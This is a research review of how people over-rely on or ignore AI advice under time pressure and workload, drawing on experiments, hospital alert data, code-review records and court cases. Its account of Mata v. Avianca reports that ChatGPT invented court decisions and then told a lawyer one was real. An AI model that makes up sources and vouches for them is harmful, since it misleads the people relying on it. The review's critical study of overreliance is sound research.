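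The researchers conclude that participants showed no automation bias, but they tested for an extreme form of it by comparing participants with someone who always accepts the classifier's top suggestion. A person could do better than that and still accept many wrong suggestions.

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were experts too, and many still followed wrong suggestions. A likely reason is that the correct category for a mammogram is harder to see than the subject of a blurred photograph. A person looking at a blurred bear can often tell that "bottle" is wrong.

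### Expected savings

People also form expectations about how much time an assistant will save them. In early 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without AI tools. Yu and colleagues report that the developers expected the tools to make them faster but took 19% longer with them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* adds that they felt about 20% faster. Coding tools have changed a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

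In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar misjudgement with much smaller tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. They asked 600 people to predict how long such tasks would take, and timed 1,001 people who did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
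| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how fast they would work on their own, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. The measured time saving from AI was too small to be statistically significant. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it, mostly because writing a request took so long. When participants in the prediction group imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead, they expected to save only about 11 seconds, so their optimism was mainly about AI.

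AI did make the tasks feel easier. On a 7-point scale, people reported 0.62 points less effort with AI, although they had predicted a reduction of 0.90. In their experiment with 1,237 people that included the logic problem, the researchers found almost the same reduction in effort and again no overall time saving. They suggest that people may mistake ease for speed. The same team ran both experiments with similar tasks, so the second result is not an independent confirmation.

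A wrong belief about how much time an AI assistant saves can persist because people rarely do the same task both with and without one. An accountant who asks an assistant to check a paragraph finds out how long that took, but not how long she would have taken alone. If the work felt easy, she will probably assume it was quick and ask the assistant again.

Another experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* shows how quickly such a habit can start. The researchers assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. People who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer.

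The effect was similar whether the first two tasks had been easy or difficult. In their experiment with the logic problem, Yu and colleagues found that AI saved 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no time on the easy ones. Someone who starts with difficult tasks may therefore have a good reason to use AI, then keep using it on easy tasks where it saves no time. The researchers note that this could be inertia, in which case people may not be drawing any conclusion about the assistant's abilities.

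The researchers left out wrong and careless answers when they compared times, so the problem they found was wasted time, not overreliance on wrong advice. But overestimating the time AI saves could lead to overreliance if employers do it too. Suppose a manager expects AI to save 55.7 seconds on each of 40 small tasks a day, and gives an employee 37 minutes of extra work. If AI really saves 7.5 seconds per task, the employee gains only five minutes. She has to make up the other 32 by working faster, and may do so by checking less.

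### Expectations under workload

Researchers have not compared most of these effects under light and heavy workloads. The main exception is how people update their trust from one answer to the next, which the August 2026 experiment on dynamic trust calibration examined under cognitive load. Kahn and colleagues gave every participant a time limit but do not report how the shorter and longer limits changed the influence of the labels. The 20 professionals all had the same 30 minutes.

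*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites research suggesting that language models may narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled people when time is limited, and favour skilled people when it is not. This fits the result for the data-science experts, who needed time to use what they knew.

The theories allow for load to either strengthen or weaken the effects of first experience, labels and wording. Lee and See's account implies that expectations matter more under load, because people who cannot check an answer have little else to go on. But a busy person may miss the information that would correct an expectation. If an accountant reads only the last line of a reply, any doubt the assistant expressed in the second paragraph has no effect.

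An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving half of the participants ten right answers from the assistant at the start and the other half a mixture of right and wrong ones. Everyone would then work through the same later cases, some with a short queue and some with a long one. If load makes people depend more on their expectations, the difference between the two groups in how often they accept wrong advice should be larger when the queue is long.

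## Experiments on interface changes for users who are short of time

Designers can change how a system presents its advice so that people accept less of its wrong advice. Most of these changes make people think longer, which a busy user doesn't have time to do. Suppose an insurer makes the claims handler wait 30 seconds before she sees each verdict, and she does all her checking during the wait. With the figures used earlier, a check that catches 60% of errors saves an average of 0.6 minutes per claim. On a quiet day the wait uses 0.5 minutes, so it is just worth having. On the Monday after the storm, when each minute of delay does twice as much harm, the wait counts as a full minute and she would do better without it.

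The pause delays her on every claim, although only one verdict in ten is wrong. A change would suit her better if it made each check quicker, or if it interrupted her only on claims where the system is likely to be wrong.

### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response and pushes a person to reason. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs as cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the system.

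The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

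People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forced pauses than with explanations alone. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better without help, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The pauses also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so some people may have mostly lost time despite the average benefit.

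Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that Buçinca and colleagues combined the results for the button with those for the other pauses, so it is hard to tell whether the button worked. The difference matters for a busy user because a click takes a second and she can skip it, while the 30-second wait is the same for every case.

The best evidence under a deadline comes from Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw it immediately, but they accepted less of the flawed advice.

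Newer tests of forced pauses are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of making people answer questions about longer pieces of AI work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. A control group answered no questions.

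The group that looked for assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and the group that considered changes missed them most often. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts.

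Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits. It gave the opposite result, with the assumptions group judging the work less accurately than the control group. The model also reversed the raw finding that people judged flawed drafts less accurately than sound ones, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

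Participants in all four groups rated their overall cognitive load similarly. That is reassuring for tired users, but the ratings don't measure how long the questions take.

### Explanations

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making an AI system's answer easier to check. Suppose the system reports that a contract allows early termination. If it also cites the page and clause, the reader can check the claim in a few seconds. A paragraph of general reasoning about contracts would give her more to read, and she would still have to search the contract.

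*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that fits this account. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In other research the paper cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

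Other explanations mainly persuade people to accept the AI's suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which written reasoning made people accept more wrong AI suggestions, but highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link both more elaborate explanations and harder tasks to greater overreliance.

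Persuasive explanations can also slow people down. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which different styles of explanation changed how often people relied on the AI system without making their decisions more accurate. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction without an explanation, although this result was exploratory. They responded most slowly to the most persuasive style. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the response times exclude any reading people did while it was appearing.

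*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) directly studied negative consultations. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and altered the data so that the AI system was wrong half of the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the system's answer.

Participants who found the system's reasoning clear tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision. Both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations (a combined coefficient of 0.428). Among participants with similar levels of trust and views about responsibility, those who found the reasoning clear had fewer negative consultations (−0.255). These two effects partly cancel out, so participants who found the reasoning clear had more negative consultations overall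 (0.173).

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but their experiment supports this only weakly. They assigned only the explanations at random, and seeing explanations had a correlation of just 0.105 with the number of negative consultations, which isn't statistically significant in a sample of 200. Participants rated clarity, trust and responsibility after the task, so those who had often followed the system may have rated it clear and competent because they had followed it.

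People who found the system clear changed their minds more often in both directions. Perceived clarity had almost the same overall association with positive consultations, in which right advice corrects a wrong first answer (0.174), as with those in which wrong advice replaces a right one, though the researchers also suggest that explanations do more to spread errors than to correct them.

### Transparency with less time

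Showing a system's reasoning has had better results in research on uninhabited vehicles. There, transparency means displaying the reasons behind the system's advice, which operators can compare with the other information on the screen. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that greater transparency led people to use the advice more accurately and make correct decisions faster.

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether this benefit protects people from the effects of a deadline. In their vehicle task, they varied transparency and set a time limit of either 25 or 12 seconds. Greater transparency improved participants' accuracy and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the loss of accuracy or the increase in perceived workload under the shorter limit.

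Transparency can help rushed users without reducing the effect of a deadline, so the result does not show that transparency failed. Suppose people with little transparency handle 80% of the advice correctly in 25 seconds and 70% in 12 seconds, and more transparency raises these invented figures to 88% and 78%. Rushed users do better with more transparency, but the deadline still lowers accuracy by 10 points. To shrink that gap, transparency would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information.

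### Warnings

A warning takes almost no time because people can read it once, before they start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, in which participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all ten of which had the same 60/40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without it.

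In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The second experiment's rates are averages over two versions of the task.

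| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who heard that 20% of recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than those who got no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted work. They didn't differ significantly from those who heard "80% correct", so it is unclear whether the wording matters.

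The general warning cut errors substantially in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI system was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people who worked without AI. After the system was turned off, the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that warnings protect people from picking up a system's bias, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage.

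The warnings seem to have only slightly reduced people's use of correct advice. In the third experiment, the AI system correctly labelled the samples with the opposite colour split. On those samples, the error rate was 5% with a warning and 3% without, compared with 13% for people who had no AI.

None of these participants worked to a deadline, and they could check a label just by looking at the sample. A warning reminds people to check but doesn't make checking faster, so a rushed doctor may remember the warning and still have no time to act on it.

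### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues compared ways of presenting advice in three face-matching experiments, using an AI model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer automatically for half of the session and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on 27% of pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the model was right, people did better if its answer was always shown. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to ask, but the difference was not significant.

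People asked for a verdict when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but could also ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. Those who asked for the score followed the verdict less, probably because they already doubted it. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a request for more information whether someone is more open to the advice or more sceptical of it.

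In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the model's verdict only if it differed from theirs. The two differed on about 15% of pairs, so people had few verdicts to read. The table compares this design with showing the verdict from the start, using rates calculated from the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
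|---|---|---|
| Final answer differed from a right verdict | 6% | 4% |
| Final answer matched a wrong verdict | 28% | 38% |
| Final answers right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance, but this experiment suggests that it increases overreliance and reduces underreliance. They report lower overreliance because they leave out cases in which people had already made the same mistake as the model. Those cases, 26% of the wrong verdicts, were probably the hardest, and the other condition still includes cases like them.

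If an interface shows advice only when the system disagrees with the person, nothing prompts a second look when both make the same mistake. A deadline could make this worse, because if hurried people make more mistakes, they will make the same mistake as the system more often.

Because so few of the verdicts were wrong, the experiments provide more evidence about right advice than about wrong advice. The researchers suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, and immediate advice where saving time matters more.

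### Help that adapts to the user

An adaptive system would take up the user's time only where doing so is likely to prevent an error. For example, it could delay advice only on hard cases and only for people who rely too much on the AI, an idea drawn from Swaroop and colleagues' results.

Delaying the advice only on hard cases, and only for staff who overrely on it, could save a lot of time. If a fifth of cases are hard and half of the staff overrely, the delay would add an average of 1.4 seconds per case instead of 14, provided that delays on hard cases are no longer than on other cases.

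The evidence is exploratory because the researchers found the pattern by dividing up data they had already collected. With several ways to divide people and puzzles, some differences will appear by chance. To test the pattern, they would need to randomly assign new participants to adaptive or fixed help and compare both accuracy and time.

A working system would also have to identify overreliers, which is hard when the AI is usually right. If the AI is 95% accurate, a user sees about five wrong recommendations in 100 cases, and the employer has to find out which five they are. Suppose the employer labels anyone who accepts at least three of the five as an overrelier. A person who accepts 40% of wrong advice in the long run would get that label about 32% of the time.

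Judging which cases are easy is also a problem. If the system relies on its own confidence, it will show advice immediately when it is confident and wrong, which is when a pause would help most.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting operators set the automation's level of transparency themselves made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

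### The remedies compared

The interface changes with the clearest tests under a real time limit are asking users for a first answer and increasing transparency. Haduong and Smith tested explanations, but they combined the time limit with a monetary penalty.

Transparency has the best support for users with only seconds per case, because it improved decisions without slowing people down. Asking users to answer before they see the AI's advice takes extra seconds, which are easier to justify when errors are serious. Warnings and advice on request take less time, but researchers still need to test them with people who are in a hurry.

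| Remedy | When advice is wrong | When advice is right | Cost in time | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer before advice | Less overreliance in the timed puzzles | No loss of overall accuracy in the timed puzzles | 14 seconds per puzzle | Yes |
| 30-second wait | Less overreliance, but only in results combined with other pauses | Unclear | Up to 30 seconds per case | No |
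| Questions about an AI plan | No significant change from asking none | No significant change | Time to answer the questions | No |
| Explanations | Help if they make checking easy, and can otherwise persuade | Mixed | Reading time | Partly, with a monetary penalty |
| Transparency | More accurate use of advice overall | More accurate use of advice overall | None found in one experiment | Yes |
| Warning | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | Little change | A few seconds, once | No |
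| Advice on request | No significant change | Lower accuracy | A key press when wanted | No |
| Advice only on disagreement | More final errors | Fewer final errors | A second look at about 15% of pairs | No |
| Adaptive help | Promising for overreliers on hard puzzles | Unknown | Potentially small | Exploratory analysis only |

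## Evidence from workplaces: records, surveys and investigated errors

In the experiments, researchers decided how busy each participant was, and most participants worked for no more than a few hours. Workplace data can show what busy people do over months or years, but they rarely show that people do it because they are busy. Employers do not assign work at random. For example, a clinic may give its most experienced doctor the sickest patients, and a company that buys AI tools may raise its targets at the same time.

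### Alerts that clinicians override

Long before chatbots, clinics installed software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and reminds them of overdue care, such as a vaccination. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts, according to research summarized by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. If load makes people ignore good advice, the effect should appear in how clinicians respond to these alerts.

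Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for the overrides. Clinicians may receive more information than they have time to sort, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it too often. The researchers analyzed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The table compares how many reminders clinicians accepted when they were below or above the median on each measure.

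| Measure | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Illnesses per patient | 23.5% | 18.9% |

The number of visits made almost no difference. Acceptance was lower among clinicians who received more reminders per visit, and among those who received more repeated reminders for the same patient within a year. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that acceptance fell by 30% for each extra reminder per visit. The link between acceptance and patients' illnesses was narrowly short of statistical significance after the same adjustment. Clinicians did not become less responsive over time to six newly launched reminders, which counts against the second explanation.

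A 30% relative fall in the acceptance rate with each added reminder roughly cancels the benefit of sending it. Suppose a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 30% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With three reminders she would accept 21%, or 0.63 per visit, and with four, 14.7%, or 0.59. Clinicians may have time to act on about the same number of reminders at each visit, however many the software sends.

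The result for visits is weak evidence about time pressure, because a doctor who works one crowded day a week has fewer visits per year than a doctor with a calm full-time schedule. To find out whether rushing leads to overrides, researchers would have to compare the same doctor's busy and quiet hours.

Some clinicians may also have had many repeats because they accepted few reminders, rather than accepting few because they had many repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder, the software may show it again at the patient's next visit, which adds to both her reminders and her repeats.

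The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of 326,000 drug alerts, so load had almost no room to lower the rate further. But overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of research on hospital systems, notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, she already knows of an exception, or she has a good clinical reason. Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to judge which were appropriate, so their study shows low reliance but not how much of it was underreliance.

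Earlier research they cite is mixed. One study counted only inappropriate overrides, a closer measure of underreliance, and found more of them when clinicians received more non-critical alerts at the same time. A systematic review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff blamed time pressure, information overload and badly timed alerts for alert fatigue. One explained that an alert that appears when they open a patient's chart interrupts whatever they opened it to do. A clinician could dismiss such an alert even if it were correct and they trusted it.

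### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually full records of how people check each other's work. Developers propose code changes in "pull requests", which colleagues can comment on or approve before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

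Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
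| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but carefully reading twice as many changes would have taken a lot of extra time.

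The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not claim that quality stayed the same.

The merge rate is a poor measure of review because it depends partly on reviewers' own decisions. A reviewer who reads every change and rejects one in ten has the same merge rate as one who rejects one in ten at random. If reviewers stop reading and approve everything, the rate goes up.

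Reverts are more informative, since they happen after a change has caused trouble. But someone has to notice the trouble, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security flaw that takes long to surface, or convoluted code, may never lead to a revert. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert rate, even if the code is no better. Suppose developers revert 2% of each month's changes one month later. If they make 100 changes in March and 120 in April, the two reverts in April are only 1.7% of that month's changes.

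He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week, developers opened bug fixes more often after AI-written changes than after other changes, but they also added new features more often, by a similar margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers had no data on which files each change touched, so they could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

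The comparison between pull requests does not support blaming the fall in human review on too much trust in AI. Reviewers do not appear to have let code through more easily because an AI system had written it. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The comparison is not exact, because the company applied the labels itself and may have used AI for safer changes.

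Reviewers may have relied on AI in another way, by treating the automated review as a substitute for their own. That would be automation bias if the automated reviewers missed errors that a person would have caught. Or reviewers may have run out of time and would have read less even without the automated reviews. Managers also made part of the decision for them late in the period, when the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Volume, tools and rules changed together at a single company, so the data are not enough to separate these causes.

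Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Under the rule for when a check is worth its time, using it less could be a sound choice if automated reviews catch most errors. However, He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviews.

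Records from other software projects give mixed evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories at 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed a steady share of about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

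Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to a median of 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Colleagues were already leaving about half of this group's work unreviewed before AI agents were in use. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. This suggests less attention, but comments per line would also fall if AI wrote longer code for the same job and reviewers looked just as closely.

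In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. A fast merge can mean an easy change or a careless reviewer, and neither paper linked its results to how busy the reviewers were.

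### AI as a source of workload

In He and colleagues' study, reviewers were busier partly because their coworkers used AI. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye describe a similar process in their Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees, which offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, they observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 in-depth interviews.

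Employees took on work they would once have left to someone else. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then had to correct it or coach the colleagues who wrote it. Much of this help happened in chat threads and short conversations at people's desks, so it would not appear in a count of formal reviews like the one He and colleagues made.

People also sent requests to AI during lunch and in meetings, and worked on several tasks at once while agents ran in the background. This meant repeatedly switching attention and checking the agents' output. As colleagues got used to the faster pace, they expected more, and people relied on AI more to keep up. One engineer said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

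If Ranganathan and Ye are right, workload and reliance on AI each increase the other. A survey that finds heavier AI use among busier employees could not show whether people turned to AI because they were busy or became busy because AI let them start more work. Experiments avoid this problem by setting the workload in advance, but they leave out the growth in workload that Ranganathan and Ye saw.

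The two researchers describe the study as still in progress, and it covers one company with no comparison group. They warn that overwork can impair judgement and lead to errors, but they don't report error counts before and after. They recommend short pauses before major decisions, in which someone has to offer a counterargument. They have not tested this, and experiments with forced pauses have had mixed results.

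### Surveys of checking and critical thinking

Researchers can ask people why they skip checks. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Some said they did not have time to think critically about the output. One, who worked in sales, said a daily quota left little time to consider the results.

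In the survey summarized in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They also said their effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, adds that people may think less critically when they have little confidence in themselves. This fits the theory that people weigh their trust in a system against confidence in their own ability.

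Lack of time is a believable reason for not checking, but workers who find checking dull, or who never thought of it, may also prefer to say they were busy. The survey did not record how much time people had or compare the same person's checking on busy and quiet days. Even an honest answer may be wrong, since people misjudge how long tasks take with AI.

Less effort can be sensible. If a worker asks AI to rephrase a routine email, a glance may be enough to check the result, and her confidence in the AI would then be justified. The survey collected people's own reports of their effort and did not score the output, so it cannot show how often they accepted something wrong.

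A larger and more widely reported study has been retracted, so it can no longer support any conclusion. In April 2026, Sarah Baldeo published a paper on 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who did work-like tasks with AI. The American Psychological Association promoted it in a press release, and Time covered it. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that the journal retracted the paper after Baldeo refused to share her data with its editors.

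Critics had already found bars in a chart that did not match their labels. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* describes their objection that the title mentioned cognitive harm although the study had measured only confidence and reliance on AI. Even with sound data, a correlation between confidence and reliance would not have shown that AI use weakened anyone's thinking.

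Polls by companies that sell AI tools are also weak evidence about whether people check AI output. Google's 2025 survey, which He and colleagues cite, put the adoption of AI tools among software developers at 90%. That figure indicates how common the tools are, but a developer who uses one every day may still check everything it writes. When a poll does ask about checking, it records what people are willing to admit, and their answers may help the company promote its product.

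### Invented citations and a fatal crash

Courts and accident investigators can demand messages, drafts and phone records, so they can sometimes test a person's excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York in 2023, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research and Peter LoDuca had signed the brief. Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had not realized that it could make up cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes.

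The airline's lawyers pointed out in mid-March that they could not find several of the decisions, but LoDuca and Schwartz did not begin to admit what had happened until late May. When the court ordered them to produce the decisions, LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was going on vacation. Judge Kevin Castel found that this was untrue and that Schwartz was the one away. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

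The judge's findings point to a mistaken belief about ChatGPT and a check that was unlikely to catch an error, because Schwartz asked the same system that had made it. They do not show that either man was overworked. A deadline might explain why a lawyer failed to look up a case before filing, but not why he left it in the filing for ten weeks after the other side questioned it.

The evidence of pressure is stronger for Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion in May 2023 with case citations from ChatGPT, some of them fictitious. The Washington Post reported that year that he was two years out of law school and burned out when his firm gave him another case.

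Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Crabill in November 2023. According to the decision, he had never drafted such a motion before and had not read the cases he cited. He discovered the problem before the hearing but did not tell the court, and when the judge questioned the citations, he falsely blamed a legal intern. The decision does not include his caseload or the hours he had for the motion, so the claim that workload contributed rests on his own account. Even if that account is accurate, workload could explain the filing but not the false statement about the intern.

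Investigators of a fatal crash had better evidence of what the person was doing. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Vasquez looked up only about a second before the impact.

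Vasquez first told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display. They concluded instead that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, though her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on another phone. The investigators also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its operators from becoming complacent, and noted that it had stopped putting a second person in each car.

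Vasquez made an omission error in both accounts, but fewer duties would have helped only if her lawyers are right that her employer had given her a second task that competed with watching the road. If the investigators are right, she had little to do and found something else to look at.

These cases cannot show how much workload raises the risk of an error, because nobody investigates the occasions when things go well. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers who file invented citations say they were rushed. If only 20% of all lawyers who file AI-assisted briefs are rushed, this would suggest that haste matters. If 60% of them are, rushed lawyers make the mistake no more often than others. Researchers would need to know how many of the lawyers who did not make the mistake were rushed, but courts do not ask them.

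### Comparison with the experiments

Both the clinicians and the people who recommended jokes to a simulated queue of customers tended to do whatever took less effort when they were busy. Heavier load seems to make clinicians accept fewer reminders, since accepting one often means ordering a test or discussing a vaccine, while dismissing it takes a click. It seems to have made the people recommending jokes accept the algorithm's choice more often, which took one press of a button. The code reviewers fit this pattern too, since approving a change is quicker than commenting on it.

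The alert data also agree with the older monitoring experiments, in which competing tasks made people miss more failures. The Tempe crash is harder to reconcile with them, because participants whose only job was monitoring caught nearly every failure, and according to the investigators, monitoring was Vasquez's only job too. But laboratory participants know they are being watched and seldom have a phone within reach. Their performance may show how well people can monitor a system for an hour rather than how well they do on an ordinary shift.

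The size of the effects can't be compared, because none of the workplace studies can produce an overreliance rate like those from the timed alien puzzles. He et al. know which changes people approved but not which ones contained errors, so the fall in human review of code could have let through many errors or very few. Ancker et al. know which reminders clinicians dismissed but not which ones were right. Neither team had a record of what people would have decided without the computer, so they could not count negative consultations.

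## How to measure what a person and an AI system achieve together

An evaluator can record a person's own answer, the AI system's answer, the person's final decision and the correct answer. Comparing these shows what the person and the AI each add to the other's work.

### Two gains

An evaluation should report two gains:

gain over the person = assisted performance − performance of the person alone

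gain over the better of the two = assisted performance − performance of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher

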